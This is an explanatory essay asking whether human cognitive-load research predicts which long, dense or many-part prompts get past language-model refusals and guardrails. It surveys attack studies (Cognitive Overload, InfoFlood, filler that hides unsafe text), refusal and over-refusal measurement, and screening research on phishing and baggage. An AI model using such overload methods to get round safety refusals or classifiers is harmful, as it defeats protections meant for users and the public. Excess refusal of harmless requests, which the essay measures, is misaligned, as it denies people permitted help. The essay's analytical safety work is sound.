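# Does research on human cognitive load predict which overloaded prompts get past language-model refusals?

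## Refusals, overloaded prompts and how a gatekeeper is scored

Cognitive load is the demand that a task makes on a person's limited capacity to attend, remember and reason. Psychologists have long studied how it affects people who must catch something harmful or false, such as baggage screeners, office workers reading email, and interviewers judging whether a witness is lying. A large language model faces a comparable choice when it must either answer or refuse a request. Since 2023, several research groups have argued that models fail as busy people do, and are more likely to answer a harmful request when it is part of a long, dense or many-part prompt. If the analogy holds, findings about people should help predict which prompts a model will fail to refuse. Otherwise, simpler facts about models explain these failures better than "overload" does.

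### What stands between a request and an answer

A language model reads and writes text in units called tokens. A token can be a single character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts the English average at about three-quarters of a word. The prompt is everything the model receives before it answers: the user's message, the conversation so far, any attached documents, and the developer's standing instructions, known as the system prompt.

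The context window is the maximum number of tokens the model can work with at once, including its own answer. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* gives a million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, which is about three copies of *Moby-Dick* according to Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*. Anthropic's *Context windows* describes the window as a "working memory" for the model, a term psychologists use for the small store in which a person keeps information while using it. A person can hold only a few items in mind for some seconds, far less than a window that holds several novels word for word.

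A language model first learns to predict text from a vast collection of writing, and at that stage it has no particular tendency to refuse harmful requests. Developers then fine-tune it, which Anthropic's *Glossary* explains as further training of an already trained model. Part of this fine-tuning is safety training, which uses examples and ratings of the model's answers to teach it to decline harmful requests. A safety refusal is when the model declines a request that it treats as harmful. The model can make mistakes by answering a harmful request or by refusing a harmless one that sounds dangerous.

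Many products add a guardrail, a separate model that labels a prompt or an answer safe or unsafe. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, Fable 5 comes with safety classifiers that can decline requests, while Mythos 5, a limited release with the same capabilities, comes without them. A user may see little difference between a classifier's block and a model's refusal, and a study that counts them together can mislead. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) separates three layers: a classifier that stops the request before or during the answer, a refusal written by the model, and a filter on the finished answer. On one set of harmless requests that sound risky, the classifier blocked Claude Opus 5 on 17.4% of prompts and the model wrote a refusal on a further 6.2%, so nearly three-quarters of what looked like the model's excess caution came from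 the classifier.

Even the written refusals are hard to count. The same researchers compared two methods: looking for stock refusal phrases at the start of an answer, and judging the whole answer. The phrase method gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8%, compared with 20.9% when whole answers were judged, because the model often opened with a refusal phrase and then answered anyway. For Opus 5, the phrase method gave 7.0%, compared with 11.5%, because the model tended to decline conversationally, in words that were not on the phrase list.

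### Overloaded prompts and where the idea came from

An overloaded prompt surrounds a harmful request with a lot of other text, extra tasks or dense language. These features often occur together, but a prompt can have one without the others. For example, a harmful sentence could appear in the middle of a long, plainly written report or in a single convoluted paragraph. The industry tends to use the term for long prompts. IBM's *Context overload attack risk for AI*, for instance, applies it to prompts with excessive tokens. The distinction between these features matters for the comparison with people because reading more, doing more things at once and reading harder prose burden people in different ways, and there is no reason to assume in advance that they would affect a model alike.

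The comparison entered safety research in November 2023, when *Cognitive Overload* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) described attacks aimed at the "cognitive structure and processes" of language models. Xu and colleagues reported that the attacks worked on every model they studied, including ChatGPT and the open model Llama 2, and that existing defences did little to stop them. They also tried defences modelled on research into how people manage cognitive load.

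A 2024 study of long prompts made the stronger claim that language models, like people, become overloaded when demand exceeds their capacity. It drew on cognitive load theory, a theory of learning in which instruction fails when it requires more working memory than the learner has. The researchers reported getting past the refusals of GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and other leading models of the time, and they recommended the theory as a guide to designing and testing safer models.

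A year later, *InfoFlood* (2025) introduced the term "information overload" for the narrower idea that excessive linguistic complexity can disrupt a model's safety mechanisms. This claim is about the text of the prompt, and it could be true even of a system with no capacity limit, for instance if safety training had included very little writing that complex.

Work outside safety now also uses the capacity idea to explain ordinary errors. *Cognitive Load Limits in Large Language Models* (2025) attributes failures in multi-step reasoning to limits "analogous to those in human cognition", while acknowledging critics who warn against equating the two. *United Minds or Isolated Agents?* (2025) treats a model's "attention budget" as the counterpart of human working memory.

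The attack studies establish that some overloaded prompts got past some models, all of which have since been superseded, but they are much weaker evidence about why. We would expect a high success rate whether the model had run out of some resource or the prompt had looked unlike anything in its safety training. Telling these explanations apart requires a better measure than the number of harmful requests that got through.

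### Sensitivity and criterion

Psychologists have such a measure in signal detection theory, which applies whenever someone must sort two kinds of items using imperfect evidence. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) sets out the standard version. Each item seems more or less suspicious to the screener. Harmful items seem more suspicious on average, but impressions vary, so some harmless items seem more suspicious than some harmful ones. The screener sets a threshold for suspicion and flags every item above it.

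An alarm for a harmful item is a hit, and an alarm for a harmless item is a false alarm. From the rates of these two events one can calculate two quantities:

d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −½[z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A proportion of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes roughly 1, and 16% becomes roughly −1. Sensitivity, d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the average harmful impression and the average harmless one. It is 0 for a screener who cannot tell harmful from harmless. The criterion, c, is the position of the bar. At 0, the bar lies halfway between the two averages. A positive value means the screener needs more evidence to raise an alarm, and a negative value means less evidence is enough.

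A hypothetical screener catches 80% of harmful items on a quiet day and raises false alarms on 10% of harmless ones. On a busy day, the hit rate falls to 60%. The false-alarm rate that day determines whether the screener has become worse at telling harmful items from harmless ones, as the table shows for two possible busy days.

| | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet day | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 |
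| Busy day, fewer false alarms | 60% | 5% | 1.90 | 0.70 |
| Busy day, more false alarms | 60% | 24% | 0.96 | 0.23 |

If false alarms have halved to 5%, the screener can still separate the items almost as well as before and has mostly become less willing to raise the alarm. The formulas give a rough estimate of how much each change contributed. Moving only the criterion to 0.70 would have reduced hits from 80% to 64%, while lowering only the sensitivity to 1.90 would have reduced them to 77%. If false alarms have instead risen to 24%, the criterion has hardly changed and sensitivity has fallen. The hit rate alone can't distinguish these cases, because it is 60% in both.

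Quality inspectors in factories often catch fewer faulty items as a shift wears on. Stanislaw and Todorov note that this decline usually comes from a change in response bias, meaning how much evidence inspectors need before they call an item faulty. Remedies designed only to help inspectors see the faults would therefore fail.

The same scoring works for people and models, so they can be compared. In *Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age, apolipoprotein E e4 genotype*, volunteers rated 40 emails from definitely safe to definitely suspicious, and suspicion of a fraudulent email counted as a hit. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, count refusing an unsafe request as a hit and refusing a safe one as a false alarm. They gave 13 models the same requests under different system prompts and found that the wording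 mainly moved the criterion. Average c fell from 0.51 with vague instructions to 0.44 with explicit ones and 0.36 with explicit ones that included a default for doubtful cases, so the models refused more. Average d′ stayed at about 2.4, so the models became no better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones.

A second study shows that a refusal rate can fall sharply while a model's ability to recognise harm stays about the same. In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) attached a blank white image to requests sent to models that accept images. One older model refused 61.8% of harmful requests without the image and 29.3% with it, but its refusals of harmless requests also fell, from 20.9% to 4.8%. Both pairs of figures give a d′ of about 1.1, while c rises from about 0.26 to 1.1, so the image made the model less inclined to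 refuse either kind of request.

The formulas for these measures assume that both sets of impressions follow bell curves of equal width, which yes-or-no answers alone cannot confirm. The formulas also break down at rates of exactly 0% or 100%, which cautious models sometimes reach on small test sets, so both groups applied a standard correction that moves such rates slightly away from these extremes. The newest systems in the comparison by Gupta and Tanwisuth, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, answered only 28 to 30 requests each for this analysis, so their individual scores are rough. Finally, d′ for refusals measures behaviour, not internal processing. A model might internally represent a request as harmful and still answer it, and its d′ would be as low as that of a model that had not detected the harm.

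The main difficulty with overloaded prompts is that most attack research reports an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests judged to have been answered, which is roughly one minus the hit rate. Measuring a false-alarm rate also requires harmless requests in the same long or dense wrapping. Without that rate, no one can tell whether the wrapping lowered sensitivity or moved the criterion.

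### What would count as a prediction

Predicting which overloaded prompts will get through is harder than explaining a failure by overload afterwards, because it requires ranking prompts that no one has yet sent to the model by their chance of success. Percentage correct is a poor way to score such a forecast. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, models refused between 59.7% and 98.4% of prompts in the harmful test sets. At the upper end, a forecaster who predicted refusal for every prompt would be right about 98% of the time without being able to tell the prompts apart.

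Scoring the forecast as a ranking avoids this. The score is the probability that the forecast ranked a randomly chosen prompt that got through above a randomly chosen prompt that the model refused. This is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which signal detection theory also uses to score screeners. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. The signal here is a prompt that gets through, rather than the harmful request that the model tries to detect as a screener.

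The forecast must then predict better than prompt length alone. Counting tokens requires no psychological theory, and length may be a strong predictor. *LongGuard* (2026) placed unsafe text among harmless filler and found that the share of unsafe items guardrails caught fell from 76% in inputs of 250 words to 25% in inputs of 32,000. Since overloaded prompts tend to be long, almost any index of load will pick up some of this effect. Suppose that a load score put 75% of pairs in the right order and a token count put 74% in order. The load score would look impressive on its own but would add almost nothing. The cleaner test compares prompts of equal length, where a token count can do no better than chance and a useful theory of load should still beat chance.

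For the comparison to be fair, the forecaster also has to compute the load score from the prompt alone, before seeing any answers. Otherwise the theory could be adjusted to fit them. The same harmful requests should appear in both low-load and high-load prompts, because models refuse some subjects far more firmly than others, and a forecaster could otherwise succeed just by recognising the subject. The outcome has to be either the model's own refusal or the guardrail's label, not a mix of both, since the two may fail on different prompts.

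Besides prompt length and research on human load, a model's own forecasts might predict its refusals. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026), researchers asked four models to forecast their own refusals on about 300 requests and paraphrases of them, across ten topics and five levels of harm, and scored the forecasts with d′ and c. A developer who can ask the model whether it would refuse already has an easy way to predict refusals, and would have reason to consult research on human load only if that research improved on the model's own forecast.

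## Kinds of mental load and what each does to attention

Psychologists use "load" for several different demands, some of which have opposite effects on whether a person notices something, so anyone ranking prompts by load must first decide which demand to measure. A token count roughly measures the amount of information in front of a person, which is not the same as any of these demands.

### What psychologists mean by load

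Cognitive load theory, which the educational psychologist John Sweller began to develop in the 1980s, distinguishes the difficulty of the material itself, called intrinsic load, from the difficulty created by how a teacher or textbook presents it, called extraneous load. Intrinsic load depends on how many elements a learner has to consider together. A list of a hundred foreign words has a low intrinsic load because the learner can memorise each word separately. An equation with six symbols can have a high intrinsic load because no symbol makes sense without the others. Printing a diagram's labels on a different page adds extraneous load without adding any information.

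Cognitive load theory does not predict which part of the material an overloaded learner will miss. It is therefore poorly suited to support the 2024 claim that overloading a model with a long prompt weakens its refusals in particular, which would require a theory of attention.

Research on attention deals with two other loads. Working-memory load is the demand of holding or handling other information while doing a task. Perceptual load is the amount of task-relevant material that a person must perceive at once. Researchers can raise either one without adding information. *Beyond perceptual load and dilution* (de Fockert, 2013) describes an experiment in which participants kept five digits in mind while doing another task. The digits were in sequence when the load was low and scrambled when it was high. An experimenter can raise perceptual load by showing the same coloured shapes but asking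 people to respond only to red squares instead of to anything red.

### How load theory works

The psychologist Nilli Lavie developed load theory in the 1990s to settle a dispute about whether people perceive things they are trying to ignore. Some experiments suggested that they do not. In one, participants tapped the table whenever they heard a target word, and caught 87% of the targets in the speech they were attending to but only 8% in the speech they were ignoring. In other experiments, ignored words or letters clearly influenced people's responses.

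Lavie, Beck and Konstantinou (2014), in *Blinded by the load*, explain both results by assuming that perception has a limited capacity and that people cannot choose to leave any of it unused. They propose that this capacity goes first to the task and that any remainder automatically goes to other items. People therefore perceive irrelevant items during an easy task, whether they want to or not, but not during a task whose high perceptual load uses up the capacity.

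Working memory keeps track of which items matter, so that an irrelevant item does not determine the response even when the person has perceived it. If something else occupies working memory, this control weakens and irrelevant items have more influence. Lavie, Hirst and colleagues (2004) reported in *Load Theory of Selective Attention and Cognitive Control* that high perceptual load reduced distraction, while high working-memory load increased it.

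### The letter-search experiments

Most of the evidence on perceptual load comes from one type of experiment. A participant looks for one of two letters, say X or N, in a small group of letters and presses the matching key. Another letter, the distractor, appears outside the group, and the participant knows to ignore it. Sometimes the distractor matches the target, and sometimes it is the other of the two letters. If people respond more slowly when it is the other letter, they must have processed it. This difference in response time is called interference.

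In one such study, Johnson and colleagues (2002) surrounded the target with either five Os, which make an X or N easy to spot, or five assorted letters that resemble it. Benoni and Tsal (2013), in *Conceptual and methodological concerns in the theory of perceptual load*, report that people took 584 milliseconds on average with the Os, with 65 milliseconds of interference. With the assorted letters they took 775 milliseconds, with only 11 milliseconds of interference. Both displays held the same number of letters, so quantity alone cannot explain the difference.

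The effect also does not seem to grow steadily with each added letter. Lavie and Cox (1997), in *On the Efficiency of Visual Selective Attention*, varied the number of similar letters people had to search and found that interference disappeared only with more than four.

### Inattentional blindness

Response times show that a distractor had some influence, but not whether the person consciously saw it. Experiments on inattentional blindness, the failure to notice a visible object while attending to something else, test awareness more directly. Cartwright-Finch (2005), in *Inattentional blindness*, describes an early experiment in which people watched two superimposed films of ball games and followed one team. Many did not notice a woman with a large umbrella walking across the other game.

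Perceptual load changes how often people miss something unexpected. In one study that Lavie and her co-authors review, participants tracked moving letters while an unexpected cross travelled across the screen. When the letters moved slowly, 71% of participants noticed the cross, compared with 32% when they moved quickly. Cartwright-Finch found the same pattern in experiments with harder judgements of line length and with larger groups of letters. The exception was upright faces, which people noticed whatever the load.

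When people are asked a surprise question at the end of a task, they may have seen the object and forgotten it, or may be reluctant to report something they only half saw. Macdonald and Lavie therefore told participants in advance to look for a faint squiggle at the edge of the screen while they searched for a letter. Lavie and colleagues report that high perceptual load lowered participants' sensitivity (d′) to the squiggle and left their criterion for reporting it unchanged, so perceptual load can make people miss even something they are looking for.

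In their own experiment, fourteen students judged which way a striped patch was tilted while memorising either the colour of one square or the colours and positions of six. With six squares, the students needed a contrast of 27% to reach half of their best performance, up from 18% with one. When the contrast was high enough, they did equally well under either load. This suggests that the heavier load had the same effect as lowering the patch's contrast, which implies that a conspicuous enough item would still be noticed.

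### Why working-memory load can do the opposite

In the five-digit experiment, participants classified printed names as politicians or pop stars while ignoring a face beside each name. Sometimes the face belonged to the wrong category, such as Bill Clinton's face beside Elton John's name. A mismatched face slowed people by 46 milliseconds when the digits were in sequence and by 78 when they were scrambled. Brain areas that process faces also responded more strongly under the higher load. De Fockert and a colleague later found that a high memory load could eliminate inattentional blindness, making people more likely to notice an unexpected object.

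Working-memory load increases distraction less consistently than load theory would suggest. De Fockert combined 49 experiments and found that distraction rose under high load in 35 and fell in 14. The average effect was small because the increases and decreases were about equally large. Always predicting more distraction under high load would have been correct for about 71% of the experiments.

The effect of mental load on distraction depends partly on what people are holding in mind. In one set of experiments, participants remembered either faces or houses while attending to one category and ignoring the other. Distraction increased when the remembered items were of the same kind as the targets, and decreased when they were of the same kind as the distractors. The type of task may also matter. In *Increasing Working Memory Load Reduces Processing of Cross-Modal Task-Irrelevant Stimuli*,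 Simon, Tusch and colleagues (2016) had 23 young adults watch for particular letters while ignoring sounds. The researchers adjusted the number of letters so that everyone found the harder version about equally difficult. The brain's early response to the sounds was weaker under the higher load, the reverse of what load theory predicts. *Load effect of visual working memory on distractor interference* reports three experiments, with 54, 54 and 28 participants, in which a visual memory load made no difference to distraction.

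### Targets and distractors

Load theory therefore makes a different prediction about what slips past for each combination of task and kind of load. Suppose that a letter contains a single threatening sentence. The sentence is a target for a clerk who is checking the post for threats, but a distractor for a clerk who is correcting the spelling.

| | Clerk looking for threats | Clerk correcting spelling |
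|---|---|---|
| High perceptual load | Less able to detect the threat | Less likely to notice the threat |
| High working-memory load | More distracted from the threat by other text | More likely to notice the threat |

High perceptual load makes both clerks more likely to miss the sentence. High working-memory load should hinder the clerk looking for threats but could make the other clerk more likely to notice the sentence. A researcher who called both conditions "overload" would find the results contradictory.

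Two findings complicate the table. First, how conspicuous a distractor is can matter more than the load. De Fockert suggests that working memory makes the most difference for moderately conspicuous distractors, because people can ignore dull ones even under load and cannot ignore very striking ones even without it. Second, attending more closely to one task sometimes helps with another. *Attentional Load and Attentional Boost* (Swallow and Jiang, 2013) describes an experiment in which people memorised a series of scenes while watching for a white square among black ones. They later remembered the scenes shown with a white square better than those shown with a black one, even though spotting the target should have used up attention.

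### Load or dilution?

Yehoshua Tsal, who had helped Lavie formulate the original theory, later proposed a simpler explanation with Hanna Benoni, called dilution. Adding letters to a display makes the search harder, but the extra letters also compete with the distractor, which may lose its influence just because it is one letter among many. This explanation doesn't require attentional capacity to run out.

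To separate the explanations, Benoni and Tsal designed a crowded display that was easy to search. *Modeling the Effects of Perceptual Load* describes one version, in which the target was a red letter among three green ones, or the reverse, with a white distractor nearby. People found the target as quickly as when it appeared alone, so the perceptual load was low and spare capacity should have gone to the distractor. Yet *Does the absence of the load effect imply the absence of the dilution effect?* (Benoni, 2025) reports that the extra letters greatly reduced or eliminated the distractor's interference across the experiments of this type.

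Benoni and Tsal also find support in trials by Johnson and colleagues in which a cue pointed to the target in advance. The cue cut search time in the crowded display from 775 to 500 milliseconds, but interference was 11 milliseconds with or without it. Benoni and Tsal conclude that the assorted letters suppressed the distractor whether or not people had to search them. This argument is weakened by the display with the Os, where the cue reduced interference to 8 milliseconds even though there were no assorted letters to dilute it. Directing attention to the target's location may have been enough to keep interference low in both displays.

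Lavie's side has two main replies. Lavie and Torralbo (2010) argued that spare capacity still spills over in an easy but crowded display, but goes to the letters near the target instead of the distractor. They reported evidence that people did process the letters closest to the target. The other reply relies on experiments that change the task but keep the display the same. In *Dissociating compatibility effects and distractor costs in the additional singleton paradigm*, the harder task required more complex judgements about the same displays, so the potential for dilution was equal. The effect of load remained, which dilution alone cannot explain.

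The two explanations differ on whether filler must be processed before it can hide something else. In load theory, filler that a person can easily disregard uses little capacity, whereas in the dilution account its presence is enough to hide other material. Dilution could therefore also occur in a system with no capacity limit, such as a guardrail that averages over its whole input.

### Is perceptual load defined in a circle?

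Benoni and Tsal also object that no one has defined perceptual load precisely enough to test the theory. When Lavie and Cox increased the number of letters from one to four, people took longer to respond but interference did not fall. Lavie and Cox concluded that four letters had not exceeded capacity. In another study, adding a third item to a two-item display did not slow people down but reduced interference by almost 200 milliseconds, and the researchers described the three-item display as high load. If researchers judge whether load was high by whether interference disappeared, no result can contradict the theory.

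Lavie and her colleagues specify in advance how to raise perceptual load, either by showing more items that differ from one another or by requiring more numerous or more complex perceptual judgements. They also distinguish load from difficulty in general. Yeshurun and Marciano (2013) support this distinction in *Degraded stimulus visibility and the effects of perceptual load on distractor interference*, where making displays fainter or briefer did not remove the interference. But these rules determine only which of two displays has the higher load, not how much load is enough to exhaust capacity. They also do not always separate perceptual load from working-memory load. In the experiment with the striped patch, the researchers counted memorising six squares as perceptual load, although many psychologists would call it a memory task.

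The objection matters for anyone who scores prompts in advance, because load theory provides no unit for measuring their load. The threshold may also differ between people. In *I can see clearly now*, a moderate increase in load made children, but not adults, more prone to inattentional blindness.

### The 2025 failure to replicate

Until recently, both sides agreed that distraction usually falls when a display becomes harder to search. Snowden and Gray (2025), in *Reduction in distraction due to perceptual load*, could not reproduce this effect in six experiments. They had set out to study emotional images and needed the effect only as a comparison.

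Snowden and Gray's participants looked for a Z or an N among either Os (low load) or similar-looking letters (high load). The researchers measured distraction as the slowing caused by an irrelevant H, compared with no distractor, and adjusted response times for errors. In the first experiment, with 36 participants in the analysis, distraction was 56 milliseconds at low load and 67 at high load. Interference from a letter for the wrong key was 197 milliseconds at low load and 202 at high load. The harder displays slowed people considerably, so the load manipulation had worked. In later experiments, the researchers showed the display for only a fifth of a second, increased the number of letters to search, or moved the distractor from the centre to the edge. Interference was lower at high load in two of the six experiments and higher in four, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

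Each experiment analysed only 18 to 36 participants and could have missed a modest effect, but a real reduction in interference should have shown up more consistently across six experiments. The results may differ because Snowden and Gray mixed easy and hard displays at random, whereas many earlier studies presented them in separate blocks. People who know that a hard display is coming may narrow their attention in advance. Eayrs and colleagues (2024), in *Attentional Set and Explicit Expectations of Perceptual Load Determine Flanker Interference*, found that distraction depended on both the load people expected and the display they had just seen. If people do narrow their attention in advance, the classic effect is partly due to strategy and not only to exhausted capacity.

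Snowden and Gray argue that their results are also evidence against dilution, because adding similar letters did not weaken the distractor's effect. Benoni rejects this kind of inference. The extra letters in a hard display should reduce interference, but having to search the display may increase it, and the two effects could cancel out. Only a display that is crowded but easy to search can isolate the effect of dilution, and Snowden and Gray did not include one. In an earlier study by Benoni and two colleagues, such a display reduced interference whether or not easy and hard trials were mixed.

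Even when the classic result replicates, people may still have perceived the distractor. Manini, Garre-Frutos and colleagues (2026), in *Distraction Under High Perceptual Load*, combined earlier studies that used irrelevant pictures as distractors. At high load, people responded faster when a picture was present than when it was absent, although a picture they had not processed should have made no difference.

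Snowden and Gray conclude that load theory is not yet ready for applied use. Their experiments measured the speed and accuracy of responses to a target, but did not test whether people noticed an unexpected object or how well they detected a faint one. So the evidence that perceptual load lowers detection still holds, but the explanation that irrelevant items get only leftover capacity is much less secure.

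## How load affects people who screen emails and baggage

An employee reading email on a busy day can resemble either of the two clerks. Phishing emails pose as messages from a bank, an employer or a supplier to steal passwords or money, and they often contain warning signs such as an odd sender address. These signs are targets when the employee is checking for fraud, but distractors when the employee is only trying to answer messages. Load could therefore make the signs harder to detect or make the employee forget to look for them.

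### Memory load and reminders

In *Phishing detection in multitasking contexts*, Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of memory load in two online experiments. They started from memory-for-goals theory, which holds that a goal guides behaviour only while it is active in memory, and that other tasks can push it out. The experiments had 977 participants in total, whose main task was to memorise information and whose secondary task was to judge emails (Binghamton University, *Phishing emails and multitasking don’t mix, new study shows*). According to LeadingAge Ohio's *Beware Phishing Scams* (2025), participants held either two or eight digits in mind.

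The heavier load made people less accurate, but probably not by much. Ahmad (2025), in *Under Pressure, Even Trained Users Miss the Signs of Phishing*, a news summary of the study, gives a coefficient of −0.124 for accuracy in the first experiment. The p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if load had no effect, was 0.049, just under the usual cut-off of 0.05. If the coefficient is standardised and the groups were equal in size, accuracy differed by about a quarter of a standard deviation. A randomly chosen person with the lighter load would then have been more accurate than one with the heavier load about 57% of the time, against 50% if load made no difference. Binghamton University and Parker (2025), in *Multitasking Raises Risk of Phishing, UAlbany Study Finds*, both write that accuracy "plummeted", which seems too strong for an effect of this size.

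In the second experiment, half of the participants saw a short reminder before they checked the inbox. Parker gives the example "Be cautious, some messages may be phishing attempts". The reminder improved accuracy (coefficient 0.230) and reduced the harm from the heavier load. A reminder like this does not explain how to recognise a phishing email, so participants must already have known enough to do better. Ahmad quotes the researchers' explanation that busy users "may never retrieve the goal of phishing detection at all".

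People can become more accurate without getting better at telling the two kinds of email apart. Suppose half the emails are phishing, and a reader catches 60% of these and wrongly flags 10% of the genuine ones. That reader is right about 75% of the emails. A more suspicious reader with the same sensitivity but a criterion of 0 would be right about 78%. A warning to be cautious could plausibly raise accuracy this way, by lowering the criterion.

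The reminder helped more with emails that promised a gain, such as a gift card, than with emails that threatened a loss, such as a locked account. Two of the researchers explain this differently. Milena Head told Lawson (2025), in *Why our brains miss red flags about phishing*, that threats already put people on their guard, which would leave the reminder little to improve. Jinglu Jiang told Binghamton University that threatening messages are the "hardest to detect, no matter what you do". If Jiang is right, people had plenty of room to improve but the reminder failed to help them, and an organisation that relied on reminders would remain exposed to its most dangerous emails.

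### Smaller experiments with mixed results

Nasser, Morrison and colleagues (2020), in *The Role of Cue Utilization and Cognitive Load*, found no harm from load. Fifty students sorted emails into trustworthy and suspicious on one screen while they directed trains on another. They controlled two tracks at first, then three, then four, and had seven seconds to decide about each train. They tended to sort the emails better as the number of tracks grew, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted, but the trend was not statistically significant (p = 0.06).

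The design could have hidden a harmful effect. Every student went from the lightest load to the heaviest, so practice may have made up for the extra trains. The students also worked through the emails at their own pace, so they could handle more trains by slowing down on the emails. Nasser and colleagues add that the trains may not have been demanding enough, and they had no comparison group that did the email task alone. The researchers had also told the students that the study was about phishing, and half of the emails were fraudulent. If load does harm mainly by making people forget to check, it should have little effect in an experiment that keeps them thinking about phishing.

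The scoring is also a problem. The researchers say they divided the number of phishing emails correctly identified by the total number of emails answered. With equal numbers of phishing and genuine emails, even a perfect screener should average only about 50%, yet the half of the students who used cues more skillfully averaged 54%. The score as described also leaves out false alarms, so it cannot separate sensitivity from criterion.

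An experiment in *Forest or trees?* (Conway, Yu and colleagues, 2025) allows a rough separation of the two. In it, 87 people working online classified blurred screenshots of emails as phishing or genuine, and clicked on parts such as the logo or the sender's address to make them readable. About half also had to remember which four squares in a grid of twelve were blue. The regression coefficients imply that this load lowered the share of phishing emails classified correctly by about 7 percentage points (p = 0.044) and raised the share of genuine emails classified correctly by about 9 points (p = 0.008).

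Conway and colleagues took the first result as support for their hypothesis that careful thought helps people identify phishing. But less careful thought alone would not explain why people under load became better at recognising genuine emails. Overall, participants were right about 81% of phishing emails and 80% of genuine ones. Applying the two changes to these averages gives a d′ of about 1.7 without load and 1.8 with it, while c rises from about −0.2 to 0.1. On these figures, load barely changed how well people could tell the emails apart, but made them more willing to judge any email genuine. The estimate is rough, partly because the researchers selected the variables in their models step by step, which tends to make p-values too small.

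In all these experiments, people knew they had to judge whether emails were genuine. Zhuo, Biddle and colleagues came closer to ordinary office work in *The Impact of Workload on Phishing Susceptibility*. They asked 26 people to stand in for a sick colleague who was organising an event, and to fill in a planning spreadsheet from the colleague's emails. The instructions mentioned reporting suspicious emails only as one duty among several. Each person spent fifteen minutes on an inbox of 15 emails and fifteen on an inbox of 30. Each inbox contained two phishing emails, and the order of the inboxes varied.

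Participants with the fuller inbox halved their reading time but did not click on significantly more phishing links or attachments. In an unplanned analysis, they clicked more on phishing emails that seemed relevant to the event than on the others, while people with the shorter inbox showed no such difference. Busy readers may skip emails that look irrelevant, which would leave them exposed mainly to phishing emails that look relevant. Each person received only four phishing emails, so this is a hypothesis for a larger study to test.

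The earlier work that Zhuo and colleagues review is also mixed. In a simulated phishing campaign in healthcare, workload was related to how likely staff were to click. In another simulation, people under high load were less susceptible when the load came from checking whether emails were legitimate. The second result makes sense if the effect of load depends on whether the extra effort goes to screening or to something else.

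The experiments by Lu and colleagues were by far the largest, so memory load probably does make people somewhat worse at judging emails, but none of the four studies establishes that it lowers sensitivity. They also compare busier people with less busy ones, so they give little guidance on which emails will get through. Research on baggage screening has done more to answer that question.

### What makes a threat hard to find in a bag

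Airport screeners often take about six seconds to search an X-ray image, according to Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues (2019), in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. X-rays pass through most objects, so a single spot in the image can show several overlapping objects. The machine colours each spot by the average of the materials there, and a metal object behind an organic one may appear in a colour that normally indicates neither.

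The psychologist Adrian Schwaninger and his colleagues identified three features of an image that affect whether screeners find a threat:

- **View difficulty** is the effect of the angle. A gun is easier to recognise from its usual side than when rotated.
- **Superposition** is the extent to which other objects overlap the threat.
- **Bag complexity** depends on the number and type of objects in the bag, including how cluttered it looks and how much of it X-rays cannot penetrate.

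Mendes, Schwaninger and Michel (2013), in *Can laptops be left inside passenger bags if motion imaging is used*, report that Schwaninger's group wrote algorithms to estimate the three features from the image. The estimates correlated highly with people's impressions of the features and predicted how well screeners detected threats. This work is the closest precedent in human research for ranking prompts by how likely a harmful request is to get through. It also avoids the circularity that Benoni and Tsal criticise in research on perceptual load, because a researcher can score an image before anyone searches it.

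View difficulty and superposition describe a particular threat in a particular place. A researcher who has planted the threat can measure them, but a screener facing an unknown bag can measure only its complexity. Such a score is therefore more useful for designing tests than for deciding which passengers' bags to check again.

In Mendes and colleagues' own experiment, 80 certified screeners judged images of the same 96 bags, with and without threats. Half of the screeners saw the bags with laptops inside, which increased both overlap and complexity, and the other half saw the laptops separately. Within each half, some screeners saw one view of each bag and others saw five views from slightly different angles. The researchers scored performance with A′, which, like d′, combines hits and false alarms.

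Leaving the laptops inside had a large harmful effect, which the researchers define as accounting for at least 14% of the variation in scores. The extra views had a medium effect, between 6% and 13%, and did not fully make up for the laptops. Mendes and colleagues kept the detection rates secret for security reasons. Because a laptop adds both overlap and complexity, the experiment cannot show how much harm each caused. A heavier workload does not explain the harm, since the screeners who did worse had fewer images to check, 192 instead of 288.

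Screeners largely agree about which images have these features. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate a pool of 600 images. Agreement was 0.94 for clutter, 0.93 for superposition and 0.89 for view difficulty, where 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers also calculated how often screeners at the airport had missed each threat image over a year. Each image had appeared in an average of 376 bags, and averaging over so many helps separate the difficulty of the threat from the difficulty of its surroundings.

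Eye-tracking experiments help explain why screeners miss threats. A screener may never look at the threat, or may look at it and fail to recognise it. Donnelly and colleagues found that both errors became more common as objects overlapped more. When the objects were transparent, people also took longer, because the information was still there but they had to work out which edges and colours belonged together.

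These findings could occur without anyone's attention or memory running out. Overlap degrades the image itself, much as making it fainter would. Clutter is closer to perceptual load because it gives the screener more to examine, but the added items also compete with the threat, which is what dilution predicts. A formula could therefore rank bags accurately without supporting load theory.

Memory may matter more when the screener has to look for several things. Explosives tend to appear orange in the X-ray image, and metal weapons blue or black. Donnelly and colleagues describe experiments in which people searching for targets of two colours took much longer than people searching for one, and looked at many objects that resembled neither target. Widening the range of possible target colours made their search even less efficient. How hard a bag is to screen therefore depends partly on how many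 kinds of threat the screener is looking for.

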